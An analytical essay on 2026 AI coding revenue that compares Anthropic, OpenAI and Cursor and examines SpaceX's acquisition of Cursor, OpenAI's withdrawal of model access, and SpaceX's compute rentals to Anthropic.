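If a company's annualized revenue grows tenfold over a year at a steady percentage rate, its sales for the year are 39% of the year-end annualized figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, so steady growth would have produced sales of $3.6 billion. Actual sales were $4.6 billion because Anthropic grew faster in the first part of the year than in the second.

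Cursor's annualized revenue was about $100 million in January 2025, $500 million in June and $1.2 billion in December. Applying the formula to each half of the year gives 2025 sales of roughly $520 million. SpaceX paid 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue as of June 2026, or about 115 times its 2025 sales.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is probably the largest seller of AI for coding. Its annualized revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October. Revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the second.

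The last public figure for Claude Code's annualized revenue seems to be from February 2026, when Anthropic put it at more than $2.5 billion, over twice the level at the start of the year. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* reported a company total of $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for about 18%. PitchBook (2026) still used $2.5 billion in its second-quarter analysis of Anthropic, though the company's total had more than tripled by then. If Claude Code had merely kept its 18% share, its annualized revenue would have been about $14 billion by the end of October.

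That share leaves out a lot of programming. Cursor and GitHub Copilot pay Anthropic to use its Claude models, as do companies that build their own coding agents on Claude. Those payments count as sales of model access, not as Claude Code revenue.

Anthropic published its prospectus, the best chance of a clearer answer, on 26 October and updated it on 2 November. According to the breakdown Sacra reports from it, 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. This split doesn't show how much came from coding, because both categories include it. A developer can use Claude Code through a $100 monthly subscription, and her employer can pay for it by the token.

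In January 2026, Anthropic reported that computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly programming, made up about a third of Claude conversations in its own apps and nearly half of the traffic from software that developers had connected to its models. If those proportions applied to subscription and usage revenue respectively, coding brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, or $7.5 billion in the third quarter. This rough estimate could easily be off by several billion dollars, because it assumes that every task costs the same, though coding agents use far more tokens than most other software, and that the mix of tasks stayed the same while revenue multiplied.

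A survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures also suggests that Anthropic depends on coding more than its rivals do. In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 American business decision-makers about their companies' AI spending. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models but 54% of the coding category. If both figures are right, coding's share of Anthropic's business sales is about 1.35 times its share of the whole market (54 ÷ 40). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a flattering result.

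### OpenAI

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Revenue had risen nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

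Most of that growth came from businesses. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that they supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue for the first time, and credits coding agents, a new model and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. Business revenue doubled in a single quarter, according to *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) from the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp.

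These figures imply that business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while revenue from everyone else rose from about $4.2 billion to just under $5 billion. Businesses therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the company's revenue growth, even though it is best known for a consumer chatbot.

It is unknown how much of the $5 billion from businesses was for coding. Sacra puts the annualized revenue of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at $1 billion in January 2026, about 5% of OpenAI's total at the time. Newer figures for Codex, advertising or sales to outside developers do not seem to be public.

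### Coding against chatbots

Quarterly revenue is better for comparing the companies than annualized revenue because it counts money they earned over the same three months. Cursor's row is based on the assumption that it was still earning $4 billion a year.

| July to September 2026 | Mostly chatbot | Coding only | Not divided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | | | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
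| OpenAI | Just under $5 billion | | Just over $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Cursor | | About $1 billion | | About $1 billion |
| All three | About $5 billion | About $1 billion | About $22 billion | About $28 billion |

The chatbot column shows OpenAI's revenue from individuals, including advertising. Even this revenue is not purely from chatbots, since a personal ChatGPT subscription also gives access to Codex.

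Dividing the $22 billion requires estimates. Anthropic's coding revenue of perhaps $7.5 billion and Cursor's $1 billion add up to $8.5 billion for coding. An estimated two thirds of Anthropic's subscription revenue, or about $2.4 billion, comes from people using Claude for something other than programming. Adding OpenAI's revenue from individuals brings the total for chatbots to a little over $7 billion. OpenAI's business revenue would add to both totals, in unknown proportions. Neither total includes the remaining $7 billion or so of Anthropic's revenue, which comes from companies that have built Claude into software for other kinds of work, such as customer support.

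Coding's share of AI revenue has probably changed a lot since the start of the year. In January and February, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had combined annualized revenue of about $5.5 billion, or some 15% of their makers' total of roughly $36 billion. That percentage understates coding's share because it excludes programming with general-purpose models, but OpenAI, then the largest of the three companies, still earned most of its money from ChatGPT.

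The comparison leaves out Microsoft and Google. Sacra estimated GitHub Copilot's annualized revenue at $400 million in November 2024, but that estimate is outdated. Microsoft said in January 2026 that Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers. At $10 to $19 a month each, the main prices for individuals and businesses, they would bring in between $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion a year. Google does not appear to publish revenue for Antigravity, its coding tool, or for subscriptions to its Gemini chatbot. Sacra reports that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, so even a small proportion of paying users could add billions of dollars to chatbot revenue. Among smaller companies, Cognition had annualized revenue of $492 million in April.

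### Gross, net and double counting

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to count sales through partners differently. Suppose a company buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $25. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $25 cost if it counts the sale gross, or $75 of revenue if it counts the sale net. Its profit is the same either way, but the gross method makes its reported revenue from the sale a third larger.

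The choice of method explains a drop in OpenAI's reported revenue. Several news outlets put its annualized revenue at about $70 billion in September, but in October the reported figure was $50 billion. The higher figure included partners' gross sales, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI annualised revenues $20B less than previously signalled* (2026), an AI-written digest of a CNBC story. Fortune (2026) had warned in August that Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized figures might not be comparable.

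The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* says that Anthropic counts cloud sales gross and suggests that its net revenue might be 25% to 30% lower. That range comes partly from OpenAI, which has an interest in making its rival look smaller. If the range is right, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $12 billion to $13 billion when counted the way OpenAI counts its own. Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI, but by much less, and the estimate of its coding revenue would fall by about $2 billion.

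Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's overstates what customers spend on coding, because it counts some of the money twice. If a developer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor pays Anthropic $15 for the models she used, the two companies report $35 in combined revenue, though she spent only $20. Cursor may spend as much on models as it earns in revenue, so the double-counted amount could be as much as $1 billion a quarter.

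The two corrections lower the coding estimate from $8.5 billion to between $5 billion and $6 billion, excluding OpenAI's sales to businesses. The chatbot estimate of about $7 billion changes much less, because individuals mostly buy subscriptions directly from the two companies. Whether coding brings in more than chatbots therefore depends on how much of OpenAI's business revenue comes from coding, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

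### What does Cursor keep?

Cursor mostly sells access to models it does not own. Its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about −20% in June 2026, according to Sacra. For every dollar customers paid, Cursor spent about $1.20, mainly on models and computing, before paying salaries. At $4 billion in annual revenue, that is a loss of about $800 million a year.

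TechCrunch gave a more favorable account in April. Its unnamed sources said cheaper models had lifted Cursor's margin slightly above zero, with profits on business customers and losses on individuals. Cursor was trying to raise $2 billion at the time, so the sources may have wanted to encourage investors. Sacra does not explain how it arrived at −20%, and its figure may describe an earlier period. But even with a margin slightly above zero, Cursor would have almost nothing left to pay for staff and research.

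The losses began with flat prices. Until mid-2025, Cursor's $20 monthly plan included 500 requests to the best models, or 4 cents per request. That was reasonable when a typical request was a question with a short answer. But a long agent task can cost $2 or $3, so a subscriber who used all 500 requests on such tasks could have cost Cursor more than $1,000 a month.

In June 2025, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of usage at the model makers' prices. Many subscribers used up their allowance within days and found extra charges on their bills. In July, Cursor apologized for explaining the change badly and refunded the unexpected charges. The new plan limited Cursor's loss on each customer, but it also made Cursor easier to compare with its suppliers, since customers paying the model makers' prices could just as well buy from them directly.

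Anthropic had begun selling Claude Code directly to the same developers a few months earlier. Ashley (2026) wrote in *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* that Cursor pays open-market rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and one venture investor thought Anthropic was deliberately trying to crowd Cursor out with low prices. Forbes reported in March 2026 that, by Cursor's analysis, a $200 monthly Claude Code subscription could provide about $5,000 of computing. That figure probably values the computing at Anthropic's list prices, so Anthropic's real cost was lower, and few subscribers use their full allowance. Cursor, however, had to pay close to list price for the same usage.

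### Why Cursor trained its own models

Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025, largely to escape this squeeze. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets others download and modify. Starting from an existing model saved Cursor much of the cost of training one from scratch. Cursor says Kimi accounts for about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. It did not mention Kimi when it released Composer 2 and acknowledged using it only after users noticed.

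A simple calculation shows how much a cheap model can help. Suppose Cursor spends $1.20 on other companies' models for each dollar of revenue. It then moves a fraction s of its usage to a model that costs a tenth as much to run, and its revenue stays the same. Its gross margin becomes

1 − 1.20 × (1 − 0.9 × s)

If Composer costs a tenth as much to run as the models it replaces, Cursor breaks even on gross margin by moving about 19% of its usage to Composer, and moving half raises the margin to 34%. A tenth is plausible because Cursor priced Composer 2 at a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6. In practice, Cursor gains less from customers who pay by usage, because it charges them less for Composer too. Gross margin also excludes the cost of training the model, which is why Cursor wanted access to SpaceX's chips.

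The calculation also depends on customers accepting Composer for work they would otherwise give to Claude or GPT. Cursor can make Composer the default, but developers can switch models in the same menu, and many pay for Cursor because it offers that choice.

Companies that resell models have some bargaining power. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software for lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Cursor could do the same, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, so it would still be buying from a competitor.

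### How much do the model makers keep?

Anthropic keeps a larger share of its revenue than Cursor does, but in the third quarter it still spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure, up from 48% in the second. Part of that went to developing new models rather than serving customers. If all of Cursor's $1.20 went to Anthropic, about 70 cents would go on to data-centre owners and chipmakers.

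Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Excluding pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, its adjusted operating profit was 15% of revenue, compared with 19% in the second quarter. Donation matching may not continue at this level, but pay in shares is a real and lasting cost, so the adjusted figure overstates Anthropic's profitability.

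Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, almost all of it because the company's value rose. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Anthropic did not pay out this money, and Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

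Customers kept some of the money through lower prices. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. That is about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

OpenAI lost far more, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the company as "far off from profitability".

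Anthropic's and OpenAI's results don't establish whether coding is more profitable than chatbots. Anthropic depends more on coding, but OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, and it chose to spend heavily on research and computing. Neither company appears to publish profits by product, and they may define adjusted profit differently. OpenAI earned a lot from chatbot users and still lost money, as Cursor did with coding.

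### Revenue, profit and what investors will pay

Commercial value can mean revenue, profit, or the price investors will pay for a company, and coding does not clearly lead on all three. Its revenue is roughly level with that of chatbots and has probably grown faster in 2026. The evidence on profit favors companies that own their models and sell mainly to businesses. Sales to businesses include most sales of coding agents, but also much else.

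For the third, the useful measure is how much investors pay for each dollar of annualized revenue.

| Company and date of price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, May 2026 | $26 billion | $0.5 billion | 53 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Cursor, April 2026 | $60 billion | About $3 billion | 20 |

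Investors paid the most per dollar of revenue for Cognition, a small coding company, and the least for Cursor, a larger one. OpenAI, which has the biggest chatbot, fell between them. Expected growth and margins probably explain these differences better than the kind of product does. A company as small as Cognition can multiply its revenue more easily than one that already earns billions. Cursor's price also came from a buyer with its own reasons to want the company. By June, when Cursor's revenue had reached about $4 billion, its ratio of price to revenue had fallen to 15.

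Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May, after Anthropic's revenue had grown fivefold in five months. OpenAI may since have become the more valuable company again. In November, Blake reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or 28 times its annualized revenue. When Anthropic updated its prospectus that month, it had not yet set a price for its share sale.

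## What did SpaceX want from Cursor, and has it got it?

SpaceX probably bought Cursor mainly for its customers and the data they produce as they work, which could help SpaceX train better coding models. It now has both, along with an agent good enough to replace part of its own coding tool. It is less clear whether SpaceX's models have caught up with the best. The purchase has also put Cursor's supply of OpenAI models at risk, and SpaceX earns far more from renting computing capacity to Anthropic, one of Cursor's main competitors, than from Cursor.

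### Customers and data in return for computing

SpaceX explained its reasons in a post on X when it announced the option in April. The post, quoted by the technology site Vucense, proposed combining Cursor's product and "distribution to expert software engineers" (an established way of reaching them as customers) with a supercomputer equivalent to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Tunguz thought xAI had models but had lost most of its users, while Cursor had users but depended on its competitors' models.

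Cursor's data may be worth as much as its customers. The public code that every AI company trains on is mostly finished work. Cursor can also record the steps that led to it: what a developer asked for, what the agent tried, which tests failed, and whether the developer kept the change. An AI company can use these records to reward a model for the kinds of changes developers keep. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Cursor's data would help it improve Grok, and PitchBook listed the same benefit in April.

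SpaceX can't use all of this data. Cursor has long offered a privacy setting that keeps a customer's code out of training. Businesses are the most likely to turn it on, and they supplied about two thirds of Cursor's revenue in June. Much of the text in these records also came from other companies' models. AI companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on that output, so SpaceX can't freely train Grok to imitate Claude. It can probably still learn a lot from which changes developers keep.

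SpaceX could have had some of these benefits without owning Cursor, since the two companies were already improving Grok together under the April compute agreement. Ownership also lets SpaceX keep whatever Cursor saves by using cheaper models. At $4 billion of annual revenue, Cursor would save about $2.2 billion a year by moving half its usage to a model that costs a tenth as much to run. That is small beside the $60 billion price, so the purchase pays off only if Cursor grows several times larger or makes Grok much more valuable.

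### Was SpaceX catching up?

In an April note, PitchBook called the deal "a clear admission that xAI is significantly behind" the other leading AI companies. It argued that SpaceX would not need to pay $10 billion to $60 billion for an outside team to train coding models on SpaceX's chips if xAI's own models were competitive. It also cited the departure of many of xAI's founders and the reorganization that followed.

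The drop in usage of xAI's models is better evidence that it was behind than SpaceX's interest in Cursor, since OpenAI also tried to buy Cursor despite having strong coding models. According to Tunguz's figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there at their peak in late 2025 and only 0.6 trillion by April 2026. Some of the peak probably came from a coding model that xAI had offered free through several tools, so the fall may exaggerate how many paying users it lost. Even so, developers could switch models easily, and most of the usage went elsewhere.

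PitchBook called the price, at 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue, "rich but not irrational". Its $2 billion revenue figure was already out of date, and the true multiple was nearer 20.

The companies have since worked on several models. In June, Cursor announced a Composer model with 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model with about 1 trillion parameters. Training its own model from scratch would end Cursor's dependence on Kimi. That dependence is more awkward for SpaceX than it was for Cursor because SpaceX sells to the US military.

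In July, SpaceX and Cursor introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding, multi-step tasks and office work. The Information quoted Musk calling it "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, "but much faster", and judged that SpaceX was late to the market. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 earlier in the year and has since released stronger models.

Speed is a real advantage when an agent calls its model dozens of times for one task. A low price is too, but a cheap model can cost more in the end if it fails more often. Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and wastes f dollars of a developer's time when it fails. If the developer keeps trying until one attempt works, the average cost of a finished task is

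(c + (1 − p) × f) / p

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time can be more expensive to use than one that costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure wastes 15 minutes of a $100-an-hour developer's time, the first model costs $27 per finished task and the second about $19. SpaceX therefore needs models that succeed nearly as often as the best, and Musk's claim of "roughly comparable" does not show that it has them.

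The joint launch of Grok 4.5 also came while Cursor was still a separate company. It resulted from the April collaboration, which SpaceX could have ended for $10 billion, so it is weak evidence that SpaceX needed to own Cursor.

Origin, Cursor's planned code-hosting service, is a more plausible benefit of ownership. A code host stores a project's files and every change to them, and developers use it to review one another's work. Microsoft's GitHub is the largest. By running a host, SpaceX could learn what happens to an agent's code after the first developer accepts it, including whether reviewers approve it and whether somebody later reverses it. Cursor already had part of what it needed for Origin through Graphite, a code-review company it agreed to buy in December 2025. Persuading customers to move will be harder, because a company's testing and release systems usually depend on its code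 host.

### From Cursor to Grok Build

Until 30 November 2026, SpaceX had two coding products. Cursor was mainly a code editor, and Grok Build was a tool that developers ran from a terminal, a window for typing text commands. SpaceX then put both under the Grok Build name. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the renamed editor keeps the agent harness that made Cursor popular. A harness is the software around a model that gives it the relevant files, runs its commands and returns the results.

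AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the terminal tool now runs on Cursor's harness too, although it looks the same to users. SpaceX dropped Cursor's name but chose Cursor's technology over its own, which is the clearest sign that the purchase gave SpaceX something it lacked.

SpaceX also rewrote the screen where developers manage their agents, and AlternativeTo reports that the new version responds three times faster. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) emphasized the ability to run agents in parallel and argued that checking their work is becoming the biggest bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found the same problem across the industry. If they are right, Graphite and Origin could matter more to SpaceX than a faster agent.

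### Can Cursor still offer everyone's models?

PitchBook said Cursor's strongest protection against competitors was that it let users choose which AI model to use. PitchBook warned that SpaceX would probably push Cursor towards Grok, which might drive users away. After the renaming, Ehsan (2026) raised a similar concern in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, saying that developers had picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral.

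So far, SpaceX has not removed its competitors' models. It has extended the choice to the terminal tool, which now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models (ones anyone can download). But SpaceX does promote its own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that Grok 4.5 was available on every Cursor plan.

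The threat came instead from a supplier, OpenAI. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to end its contract with Cursor. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November and said it would not provide future models, including Astra, which it has since released. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

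OpenAI had a reason to act before SpaceX had done anything wrong with Cursor, because its contract let it cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. It also had grounds for worry, since Cursor handles both the prompts developers send to OpenAI's models and the responses, and SpaceX wanted Cursor's data to improve a competing model.

*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, described the decision as a competitive move that strengthens OpenAI's Codex. It also noted that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. The models' replies still reach Cursor's software this way, so cutting off Cursor did not fully protect OpenAI's model output. OpenAI's distrust of SpaceX explains why it wanted to end a special contract, but distrust and competition probably both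 played a part.

OpenAI's models were still available in early December. AlternativeTo reported that the November deadline had been extended, with no new end date. Customers can do little to guard against a final cutoff. The Next Web pointed out that European rules help customers who want to leave a cloud provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%. If revenue is proportional to traffic, Cursor could lose about $200 million a year. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and the average may understate it, because a team that uses an OpenAI model only to check Claude's work generates little OpenAI traffic but might still leave if it lost that option.

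Losing Anthropic would probably hurt Cursor much more. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, another coding tool. But Anthropic has kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX's ownership, probably partly because it depends on SpaceX for computing capacity. Google, the other big outside supplier, also rents capacity from SpaceX, while OpenAI does not appear to. This pattern suggests that SpaceX's data centres help Cursor keep its choice of models, though it could be a coincidence, since OpenAI also has a long legal fight with Musk.

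### Have customers or staff left?

There seem to be no public figures for how many customers Cursor has gained or lost since August. SpaceX's third-quarter results aren't enough to tell, because the quarter ended before the renaming and OpenAI's original deadline. If customers object to either, the effect should start to show in results for the fourth quarter and early 2027.

Truell still led Cursor in early December, and his co-founder Sualeh Asif still ran its products. Another founder, Arvid Lunnemark, had left in October 2025, well before the sale. Employees have a strong financial reason to stay. At the closing, they had yet to earn 29.1 million stock units, which would be worth about $3.8 billion at early December's share price. Even if Cursor had 1,000 employees, about three times as many as in 2025, that would average $3.8 million each. Such awards usually keep people for a few years,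 so the lack of well-known departures by December is weak evidence of whether they like working for SpaceX.

### Keeping Cursor from competitors

In June, Granda suggested that SpaceX was also paying to keep Cursor out of its rivals' hands. Companies sometimes buy a business for this reason, but economists usually expect it of the market leader. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). A monopolist will usually pay more to keep a newcomer out than the newcomer will pay to get in, because the monopolist is protecting its monopoly profits, while the newcomer can expect only a share of a more competitive and less profitable market.

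In coding tools, SpaceX was closer to the newcomer. It had little coding business to protect, so if a rival had bought Cursor, SpaceX would mainly have lost the chance to buy it. Anthropic and OpenAI had more to lose if a competitor took over Cursor, yet neither prevented the sale. Cursor had already turned OpenAI down twice, so there was no obvious sign in April that a rival was about to buy it.

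Keeping Cursor from others may still have been a secondary motive. SpaceX's reported approach to Cognition is consistent with that motive, because few other large independent coding companies remained, but it is equally consistent with a search for more customers.

### Supporting the story told to IPO investors

PitchBook suggested in a note that AI acquisitions may have helped SpaceX justify its valuation. It valued the company's rocket and satellite internet businesses at about $1.5 trillion, while press reports suggested an IPO at $2 trillion. PitchBook called the gap a "narrative premium" and xAI the main vehicle for that narrative. At the final IPO price, the gap was about $270 billion, and it grew to roughly $1 trillion within days of the start of trading.

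SpaceX asked investors to value it largely as an AI company. Its IPO documents attributed most of its future value to AI, The Next Web noted. In the prospectus, SpaceX predicted that AI infrastructure in space would help bring about "an age of abundance". Its AI business was much smaller at the time than that language suggests. The business had first-quarter revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion, according to *Elon Musk Just Revealed the Future of SpaceX* (Liverance, 2026).

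Cursor would have made those figures look better. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimated xAI's own annualized revenue at $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion and Cursor's at $4 billion. On those estimates, buying Cursor would more than double SpaceX's revenue from AI products. But Sacra also counted about $26 billion a year in computing contracts that SpaceX signed with Anthropic and Google in May and June, so by the time its shares began trading, SpaceX had a much larger source of AI revenue than Cursor to show investors.

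The IPO explanation therefore fits the April option better than the June purchase. SpaceX's prospectus described the option, the compute agreement and the fees, although PitchBook had expected the deal's vague timing to let SpaceX leave Cursor out. SpaceX may have been legally required to disclose them, so the disclosure is weak evidence of its motive.

SpaceX's managers kept mentioning Cursor when they talked to investors about growth. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, thought the cloud contracts and Cursor put annualized revenue of $100 billion within reach by December. At $4 billion, Cursor would supply 4% of that target, compared with about 37% from Anthropic's rent.

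### Renting computers to a competitor

SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion and net income of $4.4 billion in the third quarter, after a net loss of $541 million in the second. The AI unit made its first profit. SpaceX's operating income was $2.79 billion, of which satellite internet earned $2.37 billion, according to Gerut. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together, so the AI unit's profit was probably modest unless the rocket business lost a lot.

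SpaceX got 34.5% of its revenue from one customer, which it called "Customer B". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. That share comes to about $5 billion, roughly half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter.

| 2026 | AI unit's revenue | Paid by Anthropic | AI unit's operating result |
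|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $0.82 billion | Nothing | −$2.47 billion |
| April to June | $2.56 billion | About $1.5 billion | −$1.26 billion |
| July to September | $7.56 billion | About $5.0 billion | First profit |

Anthropic accounted for about 70% of the AI unit's growth between the second and third quarters. Cursor accounted for about a tenth, contributing an estimated $530 million in the 48 days that SpaceX owned it that quarter. Annual figures correct for that short period. From December, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than nine times Cursor's annualized revenue in June.

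SpaceX may earn more from coding by renting computing capacity to Anthropic than by owning Cursor. Coding supplies an estimated 44% of Anthropic's revenue. If it uses the same share of Anthropic's computing, it accounted for $2.2 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter rent, about four times what Cursor probably contributed. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic also uses the capacity to train models that serve every kind of customer.

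Earning revenue by renting out computers takes far more capital than earning it from software. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment and construction in the third quarter, and *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that the company planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. If equipment lasts five years, each $20 billion of spending adds about $1 billion to quarterly costs over that period. The AI unit made its first profit before most of those costs took effect.

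Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculated that Anthropic's original rent of $1.25 billion a month would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month, based on construction costs of $2.7 million per megawatt from an early draft of the prospectus. That construction cost almost certainly leaves out the chips, which usually cost more than the rest of a data centre. At about $30,000 each, the 325,000 chips in the original contract would cost nearly $10 billion, or eight months' rent before electricity and staff. This would still be an excellent return if Anthropic stayed long enough.

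Anthropic's contracts could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A short contract would let SpaceX take the capacity back for its own models. The companies later moved the earliest notice dates to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic could leave one by early April 2027 and both by the end of May.

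Until then, SpaceX earns money from both Cursor and Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor. If developers move from Cursor to Claude Code, SpaceX loses subscriptions, but Anthropic has more need for its data centres. If they stay with Cursor and choose Claude, Cursor pays Anthropic, which paid SpaceX rent equal to 30% of its own third-quarter revenue. The rent is largely fixed, so SpaceX doesn't get back 30 cents of each extra dollar Cursor spends on Claude.

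The rental business also works against what SpaceX wanted from Cursor. Anthropic can use the capacity to train better Claude models, which makes it harder for Grok and Composer to win over Cursor's users. SpaceX could reclaim the chips for its own training, but it would lose $3.1 billion a month in revenue, and in under six weeks that loss would match what Cursor was earning in a year. Anthropic would also have less reason to keep Claude available in Cursor.
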